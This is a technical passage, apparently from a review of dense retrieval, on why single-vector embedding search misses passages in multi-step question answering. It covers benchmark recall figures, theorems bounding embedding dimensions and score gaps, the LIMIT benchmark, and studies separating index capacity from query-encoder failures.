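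These tests used small collections, and HotpotQA is much harder when the search covers all of Wikipedia. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos, Voskarides and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a version of DPR trained on HotpotQA. Using only the question, this version placed both gold passages in the top 20 for 52% of the questions. A related retriever that searched again after reading the first passage did so for 77%.

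### What one search finds as the steps increase

MuSiQue shows most clearly how results change with the number of steps. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 of its questions against 11,656 passages. They used the smallest Qwen3 encoder (0.6 billion parameters) without further training, and only the question served as the query. Bacellar's *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports recall for NVIDIA's stronger NV-Embed-v2 in nearly the same setting.

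| | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 518 | 316 | 166 |
| Recall@5, BM25 | 51.0% | 39.8% | 26.5% |
| Recall@5, Qwen3 0.6B | 63.3% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Recall@5, NV-Embed-v2 | 77.9% | 68.9% | 46.2% |
| Complete coverage@5, BM25 | 17.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Complete coverage@5, Qwen3 0.6B | 32.2% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen3 encoder retrieved all the gold passages for about a third of the two-step questions and none of the four-step ones. The four-step result should be read with caution, because a list of five passages that must include four gold ones has room for only one mistake. Qiu and colleagues' own retriever, which searches in steps, found all four for only 6.1% of these questions. Kang and Li also found that a single search retrieved the full chain for only 7% of three-step questions.

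When the search fails on a two-step question, it usually still finds one of the two gold passages. The encoder's recall of 63.3% and complete coverage of 32.2% mean that it found exactly one passage for about 62% of the questions and neither for only about 6%. These figures don't show which passage it found, but the Harlow example suggests that it is more often the one about something the question names.

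Longer chains fit this pattern even better. Qiu and colleagues extended HotpotQA questions to three, four and five steps, naming only the starting point, and searched 554,812 passages. Recall@10 was 42.3% for three steps, 29.2% for four and 24.0% for five. Multiplying recall by the number of gold passages gives averages of 1.27, 1.17 and 1.20 gold passages found per question, so the search found little more than one regardless of how many the question needed. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by removing questions whose last passage BM25 could find from the question and including passages with wording similar to the gold ones.

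On MuSiQue, a single search finds many of the later passages. With NV-Embed-v2, Bacellar found the passage for the last step among the first ten results for 69.1% of 514 questions. That passage often matches part of the question, as B matches the topic of birth in the Harlow example, and a collection of under 12,000 passages may contain few others that match as well. A single search would miss the passage more often in a private archive with hundreds of similar biographies or contracts.

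### Better encoders, more training and longer lists

A better encoder finds more of the needed passages but still misses many. Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), in *The Commercial Tax*, ran 13 embedding models on the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions, again with the question as the only query. Recall@5 ranged from 54% for Voyage AI's voyage-3.5 to 70% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, released in July 2026. NV-Embed-v2 was statistically tied with Nemotron. Even the best model left 30% of the gold passages out of its top five results.

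Training on multi-step questions didn't help in Qiu and colleagues' test. They fine-tuned the Qwen3 query encoder on 1,800 MuSiQue questions, again using only the question text. Recall@5 fell from 55.1% to 54.6%, and complete coverage@5 stayed at 18.9%. This may be partly because MuSiQue's training questions share no single-step questions, answers or gold paragraphs with its test questions. Even if the encoder learned that a question about a birthplace requires a biography, it couldn't learn from the training set whose biography a new question required.

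This was one training run on a small set of questions, so training on much more data might still help. But a similar amount of training more than doubled complete coverage when the query also contained the passages already found, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain the failure.

Another possible remedy is to return more passages. In Sanchez and Dehnad's test, returning ten results instead of five raised recall by 8 to 11 points for all 13 models. But this also gives the language model that writes the answer more irrelevant text. Kang and Li measured the effect on 92 MuSiQue questions that a single search could answer, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers. Returning ten passages instead of five raised the share of questions for which the search found all the gold passages from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. When Kang and Li kept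 only the gold passages from the ten, accuracy reached 79%. The extra text might affect a stronger model less.

### When the encoder already knows the missing name

The argument from the two archives has one exception. An encoder that learned in training who designed the Sydney Opera House could place the question close to passages about Utzon, even though the question doesn't name him. Many current encoders, including the Qwen3 models, started out as language models and may have kept some of this knowledge. There seems to be no direct test of whether encoders use it this way, but several studies have looked for a similar ability in language models.

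*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used 45,595 prompts that described a bridge entity, the link between two facts, without naming it. It tested whether a description pointing to Stevie Wonder, for example, made the model's internal state favour that name, and whether the model then used it for the next fact. The evidence was strong for up to 23% of the 52 kinds of fact combinations, where the effect appeared in more than 80% of cases, but the ability was not very widespread overall.

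Some apparent successes may come from guessing. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tried to exclude such cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the two facts only 6.1% of the time without writing anything down, even with a hint to identify the bridge entity first. It did much better when it could write out the intermediate step. The study suggests that the model often identifies the bridge entity too late in its processing to use it to recall the next fact. An encoder has the same limit, because it produces a vector without writing any text first.

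*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows that models can be trained to reason through several steps internally, though this takes a great deal of data. The models learned to answer questions such as who taught the adviser of a certain person's instructor. Information about up to four bridge entities appeared at the last position of the input, and earlier layers of the network handled earlier steps. An encoder that takes its vector from that position could in principle pass this information on to the search, but only for facts it had seen in training, so it could not supply the Harlow bridge.

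One MuSiQue question asks for the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. The composer is Vivaldi, the city is Venice, and the bridge is the Rialto. An encoder might have learned these facts, or it might simply associate famous bridges with Venice, and either would raise its score. Results on Wikipedia questions could therefore overstate how well an encoder would do on private collections. One way to test this would be to run the same questions twice, once with the real names and once with invented names in both the questions and the passages.

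## How many different result sets can one vector space return?

Even if an encoder could supply every missing name, the search would still have to return several passages with one query vector, and for some sets of passages no query vector can do that. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and length 1, so they lie on a circle. Four passages are at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and a query returns the two nearest to it. A query at 15 degrees returns the passages at 0 and 30, and one at 225 degrees returns those at 0 and 90. But no query returns the passages at 0 and 60, because the passage at 30 or the one at 90 is always nearer to the query than one of them. Only four of the six possible pairs can be the top two.

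A third coordinate solves the problem for four passages. If their vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a query pointing midway between any two corners returns that pair. Real encoders produce vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but they also serve millions of passages. Weller, Boratko and colleagues argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that the number of dimensions still limits which sets of passages these encoders can return.

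### The packing theorem

Take n passages and all the different sets of k passages that a user might want. The number of these sets is written $\binom{n}{k}$. Suppose that for every set there is a query vector that scores each passage in the set at least 2γ higher than each passage outside it. This difference of 2γ is the score gap. If all vectors have length 1 and d coordinates, Weller and colleagues prove that

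$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The proof shows that the query vectors must lie some distance apart and then counts how many fit into the space. Take two different sets, S and T, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some passage i is in S but not in T, and some passage j is in T but not in S. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding these two inequalities gives

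$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the passage vectors. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and $v_i-v_j$ has length at most 2. So $u_S-u_T$ has length at least 2γ, which means that any two query vectors lie at least 2γ apart.

Balls of radius γ centered on the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones, which is the bound in the theorem.

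For a million passages and k = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible sets. If γ = 0.1, which means a score gap of 0.2, the right-hand side is 11^d. Since 11⁵¹ is about 1.3 × 10⁵³ and 11⁵² is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁴, the vectors need at least 52 dimensions. The theorem doesn't show that 52 are enough.

At this gap, the minimum number of dimensions grows slowly with the collection and much faster with k. For k = 10, it rises from 52 at a million passages to 81 at a billion. For k = 1,000, it rises from 3,296 to 6,177 over the same range, and the latter exceeds the 4,096 dimensions of the largest common encoders. Weller and colleagues consider a gap of 0.2 roughly standard for real models and conclude that the required number can already exceed what search systems use.

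Weller and colleagues argue that users could ask for almost any set of documents by combining conditions, though no one will ever ask for every possible set. The QUEST benchmark, for example, includes the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". With 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query, QUEST has about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible result sets but only 3,357 test queries. Whether the untested sets matter depends on what people search for, which the theorem doesn't cover.

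### Vectors optimised on the answers

Weller and colleagues removed the encoder to find out how many dimensions are needed in practice. They gave every passage and query its own vector, called a free embedding, and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test answers. A real encoder cannot do this because it has to compute its vectors from text, so the experiment was meant to show the best possible case.

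The task was to return every pair of passages, so k was 2. For each number of dimensions, Weller and colleagues added passages until the optimisation could no longer get every pair right. With 4 dimensions this happened at 10 passages, with 18 at 99 and with 45 at 626. A cubic curve fitted these results closely, and they extended it to the sizes of real embeddings:

| Dimensions | Extrapolated limit for returning every pair |
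|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 passages |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent all combinations of documents in web-scale search. They extrapolate a very long way, from 45 dimensions to 4,096, and the result doesn't predict whether a search system will be useful. DPR uses 768 dimensions to search 21 million passages, about twelve times as many as the table's limit for that dimension. It works well because its users need only a tiny share of the possible pairs.

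### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a benchmark that uses very simple text to test different combinations of relevant passages. Each passage lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two passages are correct answers.

LIMIT is difficult because of how its right answers overlap. All the right answers come from 46 of its 50,000 profiles. These 46 form 1,035 pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them. So each of the 46 profiles has to rank at the top with almost every one of the other 45, depending on the query. A small version of the benchmark leaves out the other 49,954 profiles.

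| Model | Dimensions | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles | Recall@20, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
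| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |

No encoder with a single vector per text reached 20% recall on the full benchmark, even when it could return 100 results to find two profiles. On the small version, picking 20 of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of 43%, so Qwen3's 73.8% is less impressive than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

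BM25 does well because it treats each distinct word as a separate coordinate, and LIMIT's queries repeat the words in the profiles. Weller and colleagues tested this by replacing the liked items in the profiles of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, which left BM25 behind most of the single-vector encoders. GTE-ModernColBERT computes its score by comparing several vectors per text. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) proves that a single vector can need very many dimensions to imitate this kind of score.

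Shortening the vectors lowers the scores. Promptriever's Recall@100 on the full benchmark was 18.9% with 4,096 dimensions, 12.8% with 1,024 and 1.8% with 256. But Qwen3 scored almost the same with 1,024 dimensions (4.6%) as with 4,096 (4.8%). It also had the highest score of the six single-vector encoders on BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, but the second-lowest on LIMIT.

Current encoders handle LIMIT badly, but their failures don't show that a 4,096-dimensional space is too small for the task. The free embeddings returned every pair of 46 passages with only 12 dimensions, and one more coordinate could keep the other 49,954 profiles out of every query's results. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures on the small version suggest other weaknesses, and fine-tuning an encoder on similar queries barely helped.

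### Every pair in four dimensions

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of up to k passages, however large the collection is. For example, four dimensions are enough to return every pair. These figures are for dot products, and cosine similarity needs at most one more dimension.

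The construction is simple enough to work through. Number the passages t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give passage t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To return passages 2 and 5, look for a formula that is highest at t = 2 and t = 5 and lower everywhere else. One such formula is

$$100-\big((t-2)(t-5)\big)^2=140t-69t^2+14t^3-t^4$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of the passage vector with (140, −69, 14, −1), so that is the query vector. Passages 2 and 5 each score 100, passages 3 and 4 score 96, passages 1 and 6 score 84, and passage 7 scores 0. Passages 2 and 5 would still rank first if we added a billion more passages, because the squared term is positive for all the new ones and so they score below 100. The same method works for any other pair. To return k passages, the polynomial needs degree 2k, so the vectors need 2k coordinates.

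This doesn't contradict the packing theorem, which requires a fixed score gap between vectors of length 1. Here the vectors get enormous, and scaling them to length 1 makes the gaps tiny. Bangachev and colleagues analysed a closely related construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs from a million passages, their formula guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁵. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has rounding errors of around 10⁻⁷, so no search engine could use such vectors.

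The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper had a bound that didn't require a gap. They now note that without a gap, the number of dimensions needed depends only on k, as work from 1985 had already shown. They kept the earlier proof in an appendix and replaced it in the main text with a version that requires a gap.

Wang and colleagues conclude that encoders fail because of how people build and train them, not because the space is too small. They also found that simple embedding methods can beat the single-vector encoders on LIMIT. One method in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* gives each word piece a fixed random vector and represents a text by the sum of these vectors, without training. With 4,096 dimensions, it reached a Recall@2 of 26.8% on the full benchmark, compared with 3.0% for Promptriever. It matches words, as BM25 does,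 so it would probably fail on synonyms too. But it uses a single vector of the same length as Promptriever's, so length can't explain Promptriever's lower score.

### Why the free embeddings needed so many dimensions

If four or five dimensions are enough to return every pair of passages, the free embeddings should have worked for far more than 626 passages in 45 dimensions. The optimisation evidently failed to find arrangements that exist.

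Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment but optimised only the passage vectors, setting each query vector to the average of the two passage vectors it should return. This fitted more passages into the same number of dimensions, although optimising the query vectors too should in theory do at least as well, since it could produce the same vectors. The number of passages grew exponentially with the dimension instead of following Weller and colleagues' cubic curve.

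Bangachev and colleagues' results matched Weller and colleagues' curve when they used InfoNCE, the standard loss described earlier. When they switched to a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-passage pair separately as a match or a non-match, they needed only about five dimensions, close to the theoretical minimum. That number was almost the same for every collection size they tried.

Their suggested explanation is that InfoNCE's shares add up to one, so two right passages compete with each other. Neither share can approach one unless the other approaches zero, so the loss stays well above zero even when both passages rank above all the others. This may not explain the original curve, because the formula Weller and colleagues give adds the right passages' shares together. That formula has a different weakness, which is that one right passage with a very high score can bring the loss close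 to zero while the other ranks too low.

So the limits of 4 million passages at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096 apply to one way of training, not to the vector space itself. They are still relevant to text encoders, which mostly use the same family of losses.

### The largest possible gap

A usable search needs a gap large enough that rounding and small changes in wording don't erase it. Adding dimensions can widen the gap only up to a limit, as a short argument about averages shows.

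Suppose every set of k passages can be returned with a gap of at least g. For a set S, let $a_S$ be the average of the vectors in S and $b_S$ the average of all the others. Each passage in S scores at least g above each passage outside it, so the same holds for the averages:

$$u_S\cdot(a_S-b_S)\ge g$$

The query vector has length 1, so $a_S$ and $b_S$ must lie at least g apart. Let c be the average of all n passage vectors. It lies on the line between $a_S$ and $b_S$, and working out where gives

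$$\|a_S-c\|\ge\frac{n-k}{n}\,g$$

This has to be true for every set S. But the average of k randomly chosen vectors usually lies close to the overall average, for the same reason that a poll of many people usually comes close to the view of the whole population. The standard formula for random samples gives the mean squared distance between $a_S$ and c as at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

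because vectors of length 1 have a mean squared distance of at most 1 from their own average. At least one set must be no further from c than this. Combining the two results gives

$$g\le\frac{n}{\sqrt{k(n-1)(n-k)}}$$

The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. When the collection is much larger than k, the limit is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Wang and colleagues state it in this form, and Bangachev and colleagues reach the same value for large collections by another method. The four passages on the tetrahedron reach the exact limit. For n = 4 and k = 2, the formula gives 1.155, which equals the gap between the returned pair and the other two.

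A gap of 0.2 is therefore possible in a large collection only up to about k = 25. Weller and colleagues' table of minimum dimensions uses that gap throughout, including for k = 100 and k = 1,000, where the largest possible gaps are about 0.10 and 0.03. The table below compares their figures for a million passages with those the same packing formula gives at the largest possible gap.

| k | Minimum dimensions at a gap of 0.2 | Largest possible gap | Minimum dimensions at the largest gap |
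|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.32 | 62 |
| 100 | 425 (gap impossible) | 0.10 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 (gap impossible) | 0.03 | 1,899 |

The theorem is still correct for k = 100 and k = 1,000, but only vacuously, because no vectors can meet its conditions. An encoder with 3,296 dimensions, or even a million, couldn't return every set of 1,000 passages with a gap of 0.2. These two columns contained the figures that came closest to, or exceeded, the size of real embeddings, so they can't support the claim that encoders need more dimensions to reach that gap. They indicate instead that the more passages a query has to return, the less clearly any encoder can separate every possible set of them from the rest.

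### How many dimensions the best gap takes

The last column of the table is also only a minimum. Bangachev and colleagues found how the true requirement grows. To return every set of k passages with a gap close to the largest possible one, the number of dimensions has to be of the order of

$$k\log\frac{n}{k}$$

and that many are also enough. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give an exact number for a particular collection. It does show how slowly the requirement grows: for k = 10, going from a million passages to a billion multiplies it by about 1.6.

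The argument that so few dimensions are enough starts with a space that has one coordinate per passage, where each passage has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. A query for k passages has $1/\sqrt{k}$ in each of their coordinates, so it scores them at $1/\sqrt{k}$ and all the others at 0. This gives nearly the best gap between the two groups' scores, but it takes a million coordinates for a million passages. A random projection, which mixes the coordinates into a much smaller number, roughly preserves lengths and angles. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if it preserves the lengths of certain combinations of passage vectors, suitable query vectors must exist in the smaller space, so it doesn't have to preserve every query's score.

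On the order of k log n dimensions are similarly guaranteed to be enough for any collection of queries with at most k right passages each, including the far smaller set that people actually ask. Bangachev and colleagues offer this as a reason DPR works well with so few dimensions. The proof shows that good vectors exist, but an encoder still has to learn to produce them from text.

### Limited precision

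Search systems often save memory and time by storing embeddings with fewer bits per coordinate, which is called quantisation. In *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?*, Okajima and Yoshida (2026) found that with limited precision the size of the collection matters again, so a growing collection needs more dimensions or more precise coordinates.

If each of d coordinates has b bits, there are only $2^{bd}$ different vectors, so queries at this precision can return at most that many different sets. With four coordinates of 8 bits each, the limit is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. A collection of 93,000 passages has more pairs than that, so the four-dimensional construction can't work for it at this precision. Keeping the queries at full precision removes this limit, but two passages with the same stored vector would still get the same score.

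The number of possible result sets is no obstacle for embeddings of ordinary size. A query vector needs at least 178 bits to be able to select any set of 10 passages from a million, and a vector with 768 coordinates of 8 bits each has 6,144. Large score gaps also make rounding less harmful. A result by Bangachev and colleagues implies that about 4.6 bits per dimension are enough to keep half of the largest possible gap for k = 2, and about 7.3 bits for k = 100.

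Two studies relate the number of dimensions to retrieval performance rather than to the ability to return every possible set. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives a formula that predicts performance from embedding dimension and model size together, whereas earlier scaling laws for dense retrieval treated the dimension as fixed. *AdaWidth* (2026) adapts the number of coordinates to the query. In its model, the risk of failure rises as a power of the collection's size and falls exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. This agrees with Bangachev and colleagues' formula, although AdaWidth's model describes ordinary searches rather than every possible combination.

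### What this means for multi-step questions

Multi-step questions require few dimensions because they usually need only two to four passages. For four passages from MuSiQue's collection of 11,656, the packing formula with a gap of 0.2 gives a minimum of 15 dimensions. The true requirement may be several times higher, but that would still be well below the 1,024 dimensions of the smallest Qwen3 encoder. Yet that encoder never found all four passages in the test described earlier.

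Multi-step benchmarks also have little of the overlap between right passages that makes LIMIT hard. Weller and colleagues measured this by comparing each query's right passages with those of every other query and adding up the overlaps. Two LIMIT queries with one profile in common, for example, have an overlap of one third. The average total was 28.5 for LIMIT and 0.11 for HotpotQA. A HotpotQA passage seldom has to be returned with many different combinations of other passages, so the number of combinations is unlikely to explain why searches miss it.

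The theorem matters more for questions with long lists of answers, such as which bridges were approved by an engineer born in Leeds. If any set of a hundred passages could be the answer to some question, every possible encoder would have some gaps of 0.1 or less.

The packing theorem also leaves out the dependence between steps. It concerns whether a suitable query vector exists for each set of passages, and the sets have no order or links. In the Harlow example, passage A, on the bridge's approval, was (0.8, 0, 0.6), and passage B, on Quint's birth, was (0, 0.6, 0.8). A query pointing midway between them, about (0.46, 0.35, 0.81), scores both at 0.86 and the useless passage C at 0.56, so three dimensions are enough to return the right pair with a gap of 0.30. But the largest coordinate of that query is the one for Mara Quint, and the encoder has no way to derive it from a question that doesn't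 mention Quint.

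## Is the obstacle the vector space or the encoder that places the query in it?

A dense search can fail because no query vector would retrieve the right passages, or because the encoder doesn't produce a vector that would. To find out which happens more often, Wikum and colleagues took 20 datasets, kept the stored passage vectors fixed and computed the best query vector they could from each query's gold passages. On 17 of the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the gold passages. Encoders that had only the text of the query rarely retrieved 50%, even after training on similar queries.

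Wikum and colleagues conclude that encoding the query is a greater obstacle than the geometry of the index. The measurements only partly support this, because the computed vectors can reflect information that isn't in the query.

### Computing a query vector from the answers

The computation uses a ranking support vector machine (SVM), a method for learning rankings that dates from 1999. A query vector u scores gold passage p above another passage n if $u\cdot(x_p-x_n)$ is positive, where $x_p$ and $x_n$ are the passages' vectors. The SVM looks for a vector that achieves this for every such pair:

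$$\min_{u,\,\xi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|u\|^2+\alpha\sum_{p,n}\xi_{p,n}\quad\text{with}\quad u\cdot(x_p-x_n)\ge 1-\xi_{p,n}$$

The terms $\xi_{p,n}$ allow for pairs that the vector u can't put in the right order, and α sets the penalty for them. If every $\xi_{p,n}$ is zero, u ranks all the gold passages above all the non-gold ones. Otherwise, some gold passages may still reach the top, and Wikum and colleagues count those. A better vector might exist, so the count is a lower bound on the best possible recall, which they call the geometric capacity of the index.

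One index used DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 numbers per vector, and another used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder, which has 2,560. The datasets were LIMIT, seven collections from BEIR and the 12 categories of BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries take reasoning to match with their passages. Each search returned as many passages as the query had gold passages, so a query with two gold passages counted towards Recall@2. The table gives recall for seven of the datasets on held-out queries, which the encoder hadn't seen in training.

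| Dataset | Gold passages per query | Best vector found, DistilBERT index | Best vector found, Qwen3 index | Fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| LIMIT | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Stack Overflow | 4.1 | 83.3% | 91.0% | 10.3% |
| Touché | 19.0 | 86.0% | 93.8% | 20.3% |
| Pony | 19.8 | 100% | 100% | 79.0% |
| NFCorpus | 42.2 | 97.5% | 98.6% | 22.6% |
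| TREC-COVID | 493.5 | 49.3% | 73.7% | 47.0% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder passed 50% on only three of the 20 datasets: SciFact, Pony and Quora. Returning up to 100 passages raised recall, but on average it stayed below the computed vectors' recall on all three benchmarks.

### Why almost any index passes the test

If a query has one gold passage and all vectors have length 1, the passage's own vector is a perfect query, because its cosine is 1 with itself and lower with any different vector. This would be true even if the encoder had given passages random vectors, so for queries with one gold passage the test barely measures the quality of the index.

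Random vectors also work when a query has several gold passages. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sum of the gold passages' random vectors, used as the query vector, retrieves those passages if the number of dimensions is on the order of k log n, where k is the number of gold passages and n is the number of passages in the collection. The earlier result by Bangachev and colleagues has the same order.

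A rough calculation shows how many gold passages a single query vector can rank first. If the passage vectors are random and d-dimensional, a query can give each of its k gold passages a score of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The other passages score around 0, and the highest of n such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$. The gold passages therefore rank first while k is below about d/(2 ln n). For the 171,332 passages of TREC-COVID, that limit is about 30 gold passages with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and about 100 with Qwen3's 2,560.

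Sixteen of the 20 datasets average fewer than eight gold passages per query, so random vectors would also give a capacity near 100%. TREC-COVID averages nearly 500, and its index does limit retrieval. In the Qwen3 index, the best query vectors retrieved 73.7% of the gold passages, while the Qwen3 encoder without fine-tuning retrieved 48.0%. The index could account for up to half of the gold passages the encoder missed.

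The number of gold passages doesn't explain every result. Stack Overflow has a lower capacity than Pony, even though Pony has almost five times as many gold passages per query. By the estimate above, random vectors would handle both Stack Overflow and Touché almost perfectly. But real encoders give similar passages similar vectors, and a gold passage may have near-duplicates that no query can rank below it.

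The test also accepts a query vector that scores the right passages only slightly above the others. If a query vector moves by a distance δ, the difference between two passages' scores can change by up to 2δ. With a score gap of 0.2, any shift smaller than 0.1 leaves the ranking of the two passages unchanged, but with a gap of 0.0002, the encoder may have to place the query within 0.0001 of the target. The SVM favours wide gaps, since the gap is at least 1/‖u‖ when all the ξ terms are zero, but Wikum and colleagues' tables give only the recall, not the size of the gaps.

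### What the computed vector knows

The engineering firm's archive would easily pass the capacity test. Because the SVM starts from the answers, it could find a vector that retrieves both the passage on the Harlow bridge and the one on Mara Quint's birth. The query encoder can't derive that vector from the question. The second firm's archive, where Lena Orr approved the bridge, would also pass, although the same query vector can't be right for both archives.

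A gap between capacity and performance doesn't show that a better encoder would close it. Wikum and colleagues didn't test any of the three multi-step benchmarks described earlier, but MuSiQue would very likely pass. It has two to four gold passages per question, and the random-vector estimate for its collection allows about 50 with 1,024 dimensions.

The passage encoder may also be at fault. Suppose it compresses a profile of 48 liked items so heavily that nothing in the vector reflects an interest in quokkas. The SVM can still find a query vector that returns this profile, because the profile's vector only has to differ from the others. But a query encoder given "Who likes quokkas?" has no general rule for producing that query vector. In Sciavolino and colleagues' tests on birthplace questions, updating the passage encoder helped far more than updating the query encoder, even though an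 SVM might have found good query vectors for the original passage vectors.

### Fitting the training queries

Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned the query encoders on queries paired with their gold passages and kept the indexes fixed. On BRIGHT, DistilBERT's average recall reached 0.957 on the training queries and 0.148 on held-out ones. For Qwen3, the figures were 0.982 and 0.245. The encoders can evidently produce vectors that retrieve the right passages, but what they learned from the training queries mostly didn't carry over to new ones.

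The small amount of training data is one likely reason. Each BRIGHT category had only 53 to 135 training queries, and training ran for 3,000 steps of 32 queries each. The encoder therefore saw each query roughly 700 to 1,800 times and could easily have memorised it. Wikum and colleagues had too little data to choose a better stopping point, and they acknowledge that their training setup accounts for part of the gap.

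Fine-tuning on more queries still didn't improve recall on held-out ones. After fine-tuning on the 5,500 training queries in FiQA, a collection of financial questions, Qwen3 reached 82.4% recall on those queries, but its recall on held-out queries fell from 45.5% to 36.3%. On Quora, with 7,000 training queries, held-out recall stayed at 77%.

Including Pony, a category of programming questions, raises Qwen3's average on held-out BRIGHT queries from about 0.20 to 0.245. Its recall on Pony rose from 0.4% to 79.0% with only 78 training queries. The same passages probably answer many of the Pony questions, so an encoder could do well by learning which passages are often right.

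Encoders that produce one vector per text aren't the only ones that do poorly on BRIGHT. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for each word piece, averaged 0.176 on held-out queries after fine-tuning, less than Qwen3. It used only the first 32 word pieces of each query, which may have lowered its score on long questions.

### A search task that averages can't teach

A query encoder can be hard to learn even when the query contains everything needed. Wikum and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which a passage's relevance depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even).

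Suppose queries for jackets can contain the keywords "waterproof", "insulated", "lightweight" and "hooded", and each passage has a three-bit code. A hidden rule turns each query into a three-bit code too. The first bit is 1 if the query contains exactly one of "waterproof" and "insulated". The second bit does the same for "insulated" and "lightweight", and the third for "lightweight" and "hooded".

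| Query | Code | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| waterproof insulated jacket | 010 | (1, −1, 1) |
| waterproof lightweight jacket | 111 | (−1, −1, −1) |

Each 0 in the code becomes a 1 in the vector, and each 1 becomes −1. Passages have vectors of the same kind, and a query's gold passages are those whose codes differ from its own in at most a fixed number of bits. The passage with the code 010 has a cosine of 1 with the first query and −1/3 with the second, although the queries differ in only one word. In the full construction the rules are random, so adding or removing a keyword flips about half the bits on average.

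A small neural network can compute these codes exactly, so an encoder with perfect recall exists, but finding it is difficult. The proof concerns statistical-query learners, which can't look at individual training examples. They can obtain only averages over the training data, accurate to within a small tolerance, such as how often the first bit is 1 in queries containing "waterproof". In this case the average is one half, because "insulated" is equally likely to be present or absent, and a great many other rules would fit the same average.

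Each average can rule out only a limited number of the possible rules, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of keywords. With 300 keywords, 1,024 passages and a tolerance of 0.01, Wikum and colleagues' formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ as the number of averages needed for an even chance of beating random retrieval by one percentage point. Training an encoder by gradient descent also relies on averages over batches of examples, so the result applies to it too, under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

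A learner that can use individual examples solves the same task quickly. Each example gives an equation for every bit of the code, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, recovers the whole rule. About 600 examples are almost certainly enough for 300 keywords. Wikum and colleagues point this out and call their task contrived.

Ordinary language is also easier to learn than parity. People who search for "waterproof" usually want something waterproof, whatever the other words are, so averages reveal part of what the word means. The theorem shows that standard training can fail to find a good encoder even when one exists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real searches.

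You et al. found a more natural case where changing the training was enough. In their task, a query such as "kid's sandals" should also return more general terms, such as "sandals". On WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, an encoder with standard training retrieved only 19% of the more distant matches. Training first on all pairs and then only on distant ones raised this to 76%.

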